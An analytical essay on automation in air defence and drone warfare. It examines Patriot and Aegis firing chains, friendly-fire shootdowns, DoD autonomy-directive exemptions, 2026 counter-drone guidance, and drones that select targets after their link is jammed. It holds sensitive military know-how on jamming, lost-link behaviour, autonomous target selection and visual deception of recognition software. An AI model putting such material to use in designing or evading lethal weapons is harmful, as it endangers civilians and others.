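A headquarters can postpone a decision about a warehouse until someone has examined it properly, but air defenders must decide before an incoming missile arrives, so they gave software a role in firing decisions decades ago. The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts it among the first US tactical weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the system over more than 35 years, has become less optimistic about such automation.

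### From radar echo to interceptor

An air-defence system handles every threat in the same eight steps. The first is detection, in which a radar sends out pulses and registers the echoes, some of which come from birds, rain or interference. Software then links echoes that could come from one moving object into a track and calculates the object's position, speed and heading. This takes time because a single echo gives little information about where an object is going. If two radars detect the same aircraft, the software must also match their tracks, or the screen will show two aircraft.

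Classification establishes what kind of object the system is tracking. Patriot's software compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria for threats such as ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Identification establishes whose object it is, mainly through a coded transponder query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a British inquiry, describes two IFF modes: Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, so one failed transponder could cause errors in both classification and identification.

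Next, the software ranks threats by where and when they will arrive. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Weapon assignment then pairs each remaining threat with a launcher that can reach it in time. An operator can still abort the missile after launch. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches and steers towards whatever the seeker finds. Finally, the crew and software assess the result, and any surviving threat goes back into the queue.

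### What the modes and statuses set

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no airliners fly. Patriot covers a lower and much busier part of the sky, so the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, a task too fast and complex for a person to direct at each stage.

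The Aegis combat system on US warships has comparable settings. The crew can select and engage each track themselves, let the software prepare an engagement that they then complete, or set conditions in advance under which the ship fires automatically. The Phalanx gun, which has only seconds to act, can search, track and fire without any input from the crew. In its manual setting, the gun still searches and tracks automatically, and the crew only gives the order to fire. A Patriot crew would call this semi-automatic. Because the names differ between weapons, it is more useful to compare what each system does when the crew does nothing.

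The weapon control status (hold, tight or free) is set separately from the mode. It determines which objects anyone may fire at, while the mode determines whose action releases a missile. The table shows which limit each setting controls and what then protects a friendly aircraft.

| Setting | What it sets | What a friendly aircraft depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Action limit: self-defence or a direct order only | The battery not mistaking it for an attack on itself |
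| Weapons tight | Action limit: only objects identified as hostile | Sound criteria for "hostile" |
| Weapons free | Action limit: anything not identified as friendly | A working transponder and current codes |
| Semi-automatic mode | Authorisation gate, shut until an operator opens it | An operator with a reason to refuse |
| Automatic mode | Authorisation gate, open until an operator shuts it | An operator who notices in time |
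| Classification criteria | Action limit: which flight profiles count as which target type | How narrowly engineers drew the profiles |
| IFF codes loaded | Observation limit: which replies the battery can read | Someone having delivered the codes |

None of these settings changes the operational design domain. A crew can switch to automatic when many friendly aircraft are nearby, even if no one has tested the system in those conditions.

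### The time budget

Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second straight towards a base. A radar detects it at 30 kilometres, and an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second has to meet it at least 9 kilometres from the base. The missile takes 70 seconds to cover the 21 kilometres between those points. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly 9 kilometres, so it must launch within 60 seconds of detection. If the software takes 10 seconds to build a reliable track, the crew has 50 seconds for everything else before launch.

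That is enough for one missile. If eight arrive together and one officer needs 15 seconds to review each, the reviews take 120 seconds. The officer finishes three in time, and the other five reach the base unless software can fire without review. Three officers with separate screens could review all eight just in time. One officer could also do it if the missiles came ten seconds apart, because the last review would end at 120 seconds, just as the eighth missile's deadline falls.

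The officer could also approve firing on the whole raid as a group in a single 15-second decision. DoD policy treats a particular flight of aircraft as a specific target group, so the battery would probably still count as semi-autonomous. But the officer could also be approving fire on a friendly jet flying home through the raid.

The time available depends heavily on the threat's speed and on how early the radar detects it. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

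| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 300 m/s | 30 km | 50 seconds |
| Faster missile | 600 m/s | 30 km | 15 seconds |
| Missile that appears late, from behind a hill | 300 m/s | 15 km | None |
| Large drone | 50 m/s | 30 km | 400 seconds |
| Small drone that the radar sees late | 50 m/s | 12 km | 40 seconds |

If the first missile is detected at half the range, the crew has no time left for a decision. Drones usually give a crew more time for each object, but they can come in far greater numbers. One officer could review 26 of the large drones in 400 seconds, but would need 25 minutes to review a raid of a hundred.

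The 50-second figure also allows for only one shot. To keep a second in reserve, the crew has to fire the first within 40 seconds of detection. The missile is then 18 kilometres away, and it and the interceptor close at 1,200 metres a second and meet 15 seconds later. That leaves the crew five seconds to see whether the shot worked before the deadline for firing the second. Keeping the second shot cuts the time for the first decision from 50 seconds to 30. This is a sound reason to train crews to fire early, but firing early also leaves them less time to notice a mistake.

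### When few tracks are hostile

Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier raises an alarm for 99 of them. It also raises false alarms for 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real, so an operator who trusts each alarm because the classifier is "99 per cent accurate" will usually be wrong.

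The proportion of alarms that are real depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. If half are hostile, as they might be at the height of a raid, 99 per cent of the same classifier's alarms are real. If a commander leaves the system in automatic mode after the raid, it will keep firing even though most alarms are now false. It would be safer to make automatic mode lapse after a set time unless someone renews it.

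A second check with the same accuracy, applied to every alarm, would leave about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones, so about 91 per cent would be real. These figures hold only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

Defense Science Board (2005), a report from a panel of advisers to the US defense secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month of the 2003 war, when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A classifier that wrongly raised an alarm for 1 per cent of those sorties would have produced 410 false alarms. Patriot's error rate was far lower. It shot down two aircraft by mistake, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Yet Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated that those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units. The science board added that with about 60 Patriot units deployed,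 batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

Whether to fire on a doubtful alarm also depends on how many people each mistake would kill. Slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the deaths from missing a missile at possibly thousands, and the deaths from hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. If a miss kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is hostile exceeds about 1 per cent. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real passes that test. If the threat is a drone that might kill five people and the object might be an airliner with 290 on board, the crew should be more than 98 per cent sure that it is the drone before firing. The crew would therefore need very different firing rules for the two situations,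 even with the same radar.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement, and it traced the causes to almost every part of the system around them:

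- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought that engineers should have drawn them much more tightly, around the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which might have given the aircraft another chance, although a loss of power could have silenced Mode 1 too.
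- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The published route for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

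*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. The two inquiries agree on most of the facts, but the British account is more useful, because transponders were bound to fail sometimes, and a battery that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy needs a transponder system that almost never fails. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

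A person approved this shot, but the approval gave little protection because the crew had almost no evidence beyond what the software had, and they had been trained to trust it. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado on its own once its flight path changed, according to the inquiry.

### The US Navy Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April 2003, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

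The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's explanation 20 months later. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

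Hawley gives a different account. Electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found the Hornet.

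The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. The official summary may have described the "ready" order by its effect. If Hawley is right, the battery had an approval step, but the person using it did not realise he was giving approval. Commanders had improvised the safeguard during a war by combining two settings, which together turned an order to get ready into an order to shoot. In Central Command's version, the weakness was instead that three groups of people agreed without independent evidence.

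An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first. Hawley concludes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, although no more missiles came.

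As a more lasting solution, the science board recommended a repaired IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over each engagement. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and better classification software among the early improvements. More than a decade later, the Army was testing another software version meant partly to improve identification, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

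Giving operators more control helps little if they cannot use it. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that crew training did not cover this. The official investigators criticised that training as rote drill. Patriot officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

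Better training may not be enough either. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley came to think that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is a judgement from long experience, and it probably applies most strongly to long, quiet watches. He also warned that a system whose crew lacks adequate training is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to, and the Patriot cases support this claim well.

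### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. The ship shot it down seven minutes later. The decision to fire was entirely human. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the Aegis system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

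The crew made two main errors. The first was identifying the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator queried its transponder and saw a reply in a military mode that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was not transmitting in that mode. The operator had pointed the query at the area around the airfield, and the query did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from another aircraft near the airfield.

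The second error concerned altitude. The airliner was climbing, but in the last half-minute before the order to fire, an officer reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three other crew members shared this belief, although they may not have formed it independently. The crew had also concluded that the airliner was flying at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The same newspaper's *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* explains that the main Aegis screen did not show speed or altitude, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller screen.

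Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that these errors did not change the outcome. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, it was flying straight at the ship, and nobody on board answered the ship's warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes. Crowe reasoned that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had defended Rogers in public on the day of the shootdown. But if the ship would have fired even with correct readings, better data alone could not have saved the passengers. The category also needed changing, because it had crews presume an aircraft was hostile when they lacked information about it.

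Kahn and colleagues say the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis, which goes further than Crowe's endorsement. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft and that its sensors had not clearly ruled out an F-14. The system had the correct altitude, and the crew misread it. A human approver can therefore introduce errors even when the system's data are correct, especially if the decisive fact is hard to see on the screen. Crowe recommended considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display would have cost very little and would probably have helped more than a second officer looking at the same screen.

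A similar accident happened on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea for threats and shot one down. The missile it fired at the other fell into the water. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ship's group with drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the crew expected. According to Task & Purpose, the Navy's investigators this time faulted the captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the accident.

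### Why some defences skip the senior review

US policy exempts several kinds of autonomous defence from approval by senior officials. The main exemption in the DoD directive covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- The weapon selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences.
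- It protects either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The directive does not give its reasons, but the conditions suggest them. A person cannot always review every shot in a large raid within the time budget. An attacking missile has nobody aboard, but it threatens people. A defender also knows the area around a fixed site better than an attacker knows a province it is searching. According to War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people have set in advance.

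The exemption is weak because it depends on what a weapon is meant to hit. A Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles would seem to qualify, even though a Patriot has shot down a Tornado by mistake. Aircraft returning to base also look like incoming objects, as do airliners if the site is near an airport. An object's approach is therefore poor evidence of an attack near a runway, though it is good evidence in an empty desert.

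Defending a fixed site also does little to limit how much sky the weapon covers. A gun with a range of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, and its crew could learn nearly everything that normally flies there. A missile that reaches 60 kilometres covers 400 times that area. The exemption even allows a networked weapon to stand away from the site it defends. The port battery's narrow sector and night-time hours are closer to the conditions the exemption seems designed for, but its commander chose those limits, and the directive does not require them.

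Friendly drones weaken the case further because they can look like enemy drones on radar, and small ones may carry no military transponder. Under "weapons free", their own side's guns would be allowed to fire on them. A separate exemption covers supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It does not require a fixed site or a time-critical attack, so the reasons for the main exemption mostly do not apply to it.

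Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review. A senior review of every ship's gun would take up officials' time and might delay weapons that save lives. A senior review might not have prevented the loss of the Tornado or the Hornet either, since the Army already had test results showing the misclassification problem. Even so, the second senior review covers realistic conditions, operators' training and changes in the operating environment, and there were problems with all three in 2003.

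The exemption seems justified for short-range weapons that fire in the last seconds, over an area where the crew can see all the traffic. For long-range missiles in shared airspace, it would be better to exempt only the automatic use that a large raid makes necessary, and to require a live feed of friendly and civilian flights whenever that mode is on. The definition of supervision should also include a minimum number of seconds for the operator to act, because otherwise someone with no time to press the stop button would still count as a supervisor.

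### Drones and the Pentagon's guidance of November 2026

Cheap drones push commanders towards more automation and use up interceptors. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use in the Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States had probably used up between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. The estimate covers interceptors in general, not only those fired at drones, but when supply is short, wasting one on a false alarm matters more. Inside the United States, the immediate problem has been unauthorised drone flights over bases. Some have reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed in the air for long periods, which is evidence of possible surveillance, not armed attack.

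The Pentagon has responded by loosening several limits. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that stopped tying defensive action strictly to an installation's boundary (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). This widened the area where commanders can act and gave them more time, since they no longer have to wait for a drone to reach the fence. It also means they may act over land where other people live and fly.

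A memorandum of 28 September 2026 then tried to speed up approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone equipment. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and that applicants must alert the secretary's office if an authority has not acted within 30 days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules on when forces may use the equipment, and does not permit compromises on public safety.

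Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. It requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the corrections mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. The same month, federal agencies signed a memorandum of understanding to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

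ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the September memorandum calls for commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is sensible, because a base commander who waits months for permission to use a tested jammer is running a risk that a form listing only the dangers of acting would leave out. But a refusal needs a signed explanation and goes to the task force, and the published accounts mention no such requirement for an approval. An official who refuses a gun near a flight path because of doubts about it therefore has more paperwork than one who approves it.

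The guidance also requires officials to reuse clearances and test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This saves time if the conditions also match. But tests that a jammer passed in a desert do not establish how it would affect radios at a working port, even if the drones are identical. Before reusing a result, officials would need to compare the test conditions with the new site's traffic, buildings and radio signals. A commander can ask for that comparison within the 30 days, because the guidance allows interim approvals only when testing indicates a low or manageable risk.

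## Uncrewed systems that lose contact with their operators

Many jammers that defend bases cut the link between a drone and its operator. The operator's video freezes and the drone stops responding to commands, often seconds before it would have reached its target. What the drone does next depends on choices its designers and commander made before launch.

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

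A remotely piloted drone uses a radio link to receive its operator's commands and send back video, and it uses signals from navigation satellites to work out where it is. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, while a spoofer imitates the satellite signals so that the drone calculates the wrong position.

Defenders can jam a drone more easily as it flies away from its operator and towards them, because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 20 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency offset some of that difference, but the link is still most likely to fail near the target, where the operator would normally look at the object and decide whether to hit it. A hill can also cut the link if the drone dives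 behind it.

Engineers therefore move work from the operator's station to a computer on the drone. For navigation, software can compare camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. For the final approach, it can track an object the operator has marked and steer the drone into it. Wood and colleagues discuss this software as "last mile targeting". Software can also choose the target. All three functions make the drone harder to jam, but only the last takes the choice of target away from the operator. Outlook India notes that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon.

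Drones that operate without any link also transmit nothing, so defenders who listen for radio signals get no warning of them. One crew can launch many such drones at once because nobody has to fly them.

### What a drone can do when its link fails

Designers can give a drone four main responses to a lost link, which fall at different points between advice and autonomous action.

| Response | What the drone does | Who selects the target | Where it falls |
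|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to a set point | Nobody | Navigation only, with no use of force |
| Loiter | Circles, perhaps tracking objects, until the link returns | The operator, later | Still advice, because detections wait for a person |
| Continue | Attacks the target already chosen | The operator, before the link failed | Semi-autonomous action |
| Search | Looks for a target that fits a profile and attacks it | The drone's software | Autonomous action |

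If a drone tries to return, the jamming that cut its link may also have disrupted the navigation it needs, and an enemy can follow it back to its crew. If it loiters too long, it runs out of power and comes down wherever it is, with its warhead.

A drone that has lost contact with its operator can continue an attack most easily when the target cannot move. If the operator chose a bridge, the drone can fly to its coordinates, but nobody can call off the attack if a bus drives onto the bridge. A moving lorry is harder because the drone must track it without interruption, and its software may switch to another lorry at a junction. A careful design would end the attack if the drone lost track of the lorry.

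A lost link may also come back. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a weapon should lose its permission to engage as soon as the evidence behind that permission fails, and regain it slowly. If one good signal is enough to restore permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

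Oktenli would restore permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved again. A thermostat similarly avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The permission would lapse if the target track, the sensor data or the model version changed before the weapon fired.

An enemy who knows that jamming restricts a weapon will jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that the weapon can keep permission for other actions, such as navigating, holding a track, relaying data or returning, and that leaving it with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good answer on safety, but it means that effective jamming will stop some attacks. He also accepts that the recovery rule should vary, since a short-range defence facing a mass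 raid needs a different rule from a drone circling near civilians.

### The directive's rule on lost links

The 2012 version of the DoD directive on autonomy in weapons covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen, or on a discrete group such as one formation of tanks, but it could not select a new target and attack it.

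The 2023 DoD directive, which replaced the 2012 version, leaves this sentence out. The rule applies indirectly, because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with a mode for choosing its own targets after losing contact is therefore an autonomous weapon and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the rule.

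The limits on time and area give some further protection. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised much of the new version but welcomed its addition of a geographic limit to the earlier time limit. If a weapon is about to exceed either limit and has lost its link, it cannot get further instructions from its operator, so it has to end the engagement. But a drone still within its permitted time and area can choose a new target there without breaking either limit.

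The 2012 sentence was also simple to test. Inspectors could put several targets on a range, let an operator select one, cut the link and watch what the drone attacked. The 2023 text requires tests against enemy countermeasures and lists jamming as a cause of failure, so a competent tester would probably still run this trial. But the text no longer says what a semi-autonomous drone must do to pass. The revision that the White House ordered in 2026 would be a good place to restore the sentence.

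### The argument for selecting targets on board

The military case for letting a drone choose its own target has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a war against a capable enemy, links will fail.
2. Losing the link should not mean losing the mission.
3. So a weapon must sometimes select its target on board.

Uncrewed systems controlled by radio can lose contact with their operators. Operators can delay this, for example by using a second drone to relay the signal. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

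The second premise depends on the mission. If a drone fails to destroy a warehouse today, its unit can send another tomorrow. The premise is much stronger when the target is a missile launcher about to fire. Many missions also include useful work that does not involve force. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can keep filming and fly home with the pictures, with very little lost.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because a system can also save a mission by holding a target that the operator has already chosen. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike, before the strike Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could also pursue a selected target after losing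 their data link, according to Just Security.

The benefit of onboard selection depends on where the jamming starts. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones. If 50 of them lose their link in the final kilometre, after the operator has marked a target, lock-on can save up to 50 attacks, and onboard selection can add at most ten. If the jamming starts 20 kilometres out, most operators lose the picture before they can see a target to mark, so lock-on may save only up to ten attacks and onboard selection may add up to 50.

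A commander therefore needs onboard selection only for targets that nobody can choose before the link fails. Fuel depots and bridges do not qualify, because staff can load their positions before launch. Mobile launchers deep behind the jamming do, and a second target may too if another drone has already destroyed the first. The argument for onboard selection works in these cases if the mission is important enough, but the drone has to search for such targets, often on roads that civilians also use.

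### Five cases and how firm the evidence is

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the same few cases, but the division of work between operator and software differs from case to case.

| Case | What the operator reportedly did | What the software reportedly did | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, Israel, since the early 1990s | Sent the drone to an area | Found and attacked enemy radars | Firm on the design; not evidence about a particular strike |
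| Kargu-2, Libya, in a 2021 UN report | Disputed | Disputed | Weak on who chose the targets |
| Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine, June 2025 | Selected the final targets on a screen | Steered the drone if the signal failed | Firm on the attack; less so on the software's share |
| V2U, Russia, since February 2025 | Launched the drone | Selected and attacked targets | Fairly firm on the hardware; weak on particular strikes |
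| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Sent the drone to a petrol station | Picked the object to hit | Fairly firm on the missing link; moderate on the selection |

Harpy does not need a link to attack. Its target profile is narrow, since few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. But the signal contains no information about who is standing next to the radar.

The main evidence about Kargu-2 is the UN report's description of attacks without a data connection. This cannot settle the dispute between the maker and its critics, because a drone that had locked on to a target chosen by its operator would also attack without a connection. Recovered software or flight logs could show whether an operator chose the target, but none appear to be public.

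In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that the drones' software could identify and rank targets and correct the flight path after losing the pilot's signal, while operators selected the final targets by hand. By that account, the drones were semi-autonomous. Pictures of burning aircraft confirm the attack but do not show how many drones lost their signal or what the software did when that happened.

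Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run recognition models. Ukrainian investigators have linked this computer to four families of Russian weapons, including an upgraded Shahed drone and a cruise missile. Some versions cost about $250, and US export controls do not cover them. But a weapon could use the computer only to navigate or to hold a target that was already chosen, so finding one in the wreckage does not prove that software selected the target.

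The best-documented case is the strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, although much of the evidence comes from the side that was attacked. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They said the drone that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain images and read code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

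Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths, so readers depend on the accounts of Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could intervene in flight. The claim about selection rests on an interpretation of the code, which outsiders cannot check unless Ukraine publishes the code.

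Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. "Fully" may be an overstatement. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software apparently looked for propane tanks. If the station was the target and the tanks only an aim point, the software was doing something close to terminal guidance, which the US directive allows in a semi-autonomous weapon. If the software would have attacked any suitable object it recognised near the end of its route, it was selecting targets. The list of object types in the code makes it more likely that the software was selecting targets, but does not prove it.

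Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Better recognition software would not have prevented the deaths, because they did not result from a wrong match. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have struck propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, a target that people chose, at least in outline, before launch.

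Jamming a control link doesn't stop a drone that has none, so the defenders have since put up about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting. They have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Moving target selection on board protects the attacker's drone from this jamming but makes it vulnerable to visual deception, which may cause it to hit something else.

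### Why the search area and time matter

Suppose a drone searches 10 square kilometres, with five civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, and its software wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian vehicles to the target profile. The area contains 50 civilian vehicles, so the commander should expect one wrong match on average. The chance of at least one is about 64 per cent if the errors are independent.

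A drone with a single warhead attacks the first match it finds. In the table, the area also contains one real target. The software recognises this target 90 per cent of the time, and the drone is assumed to come across the vehicles in random order.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrong matches in a full search | Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square km | 5 | 0.1 | 5% |
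| 10 square km | 50 | 1 | 40% |
| 100 square km | 500 | 10 | 91% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but the risk ranges from one in twenty to nine in ten depending on the area limit, which a commander can write in one line. Most improvements to the recognition model could not change the risk as much.

A longer search also covers more civilian vehicles. If 50 more drive into the 10 square kilometres every hour, a three-hour search covers 200 in total and should produce four wrong matches. A commander can avoid most of these by letting permission to engage expire after half an hour without a link.

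The 2 per cent figure also holds only inside the operational design domain, the conditions that testers covered. Jamming often comes with smoke and decoys, so a drone may lose its link just as its camera becomes less reliable. The same errors tend to recur, so software that mistakes one model of tractor for a rocket launcher is dangerous in any village where farmers own that tractor. Without a link, no operator can stop the attack.

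### The institutional push of 2026

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots across the US armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command was Space Command in 2019, and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That estimate helps explain why the Pentagon is moving quickly.

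The work of setting up the command is called Project Agincourt. An office for uncrewed systems leads it, which Hegseth had ordered into being by memo in the summer, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a timetable on 30 November:

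- By 4 December 2026, they would send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, they would consult Congress on the command's powers.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would nominate the first commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command would reach an initial operating capability.

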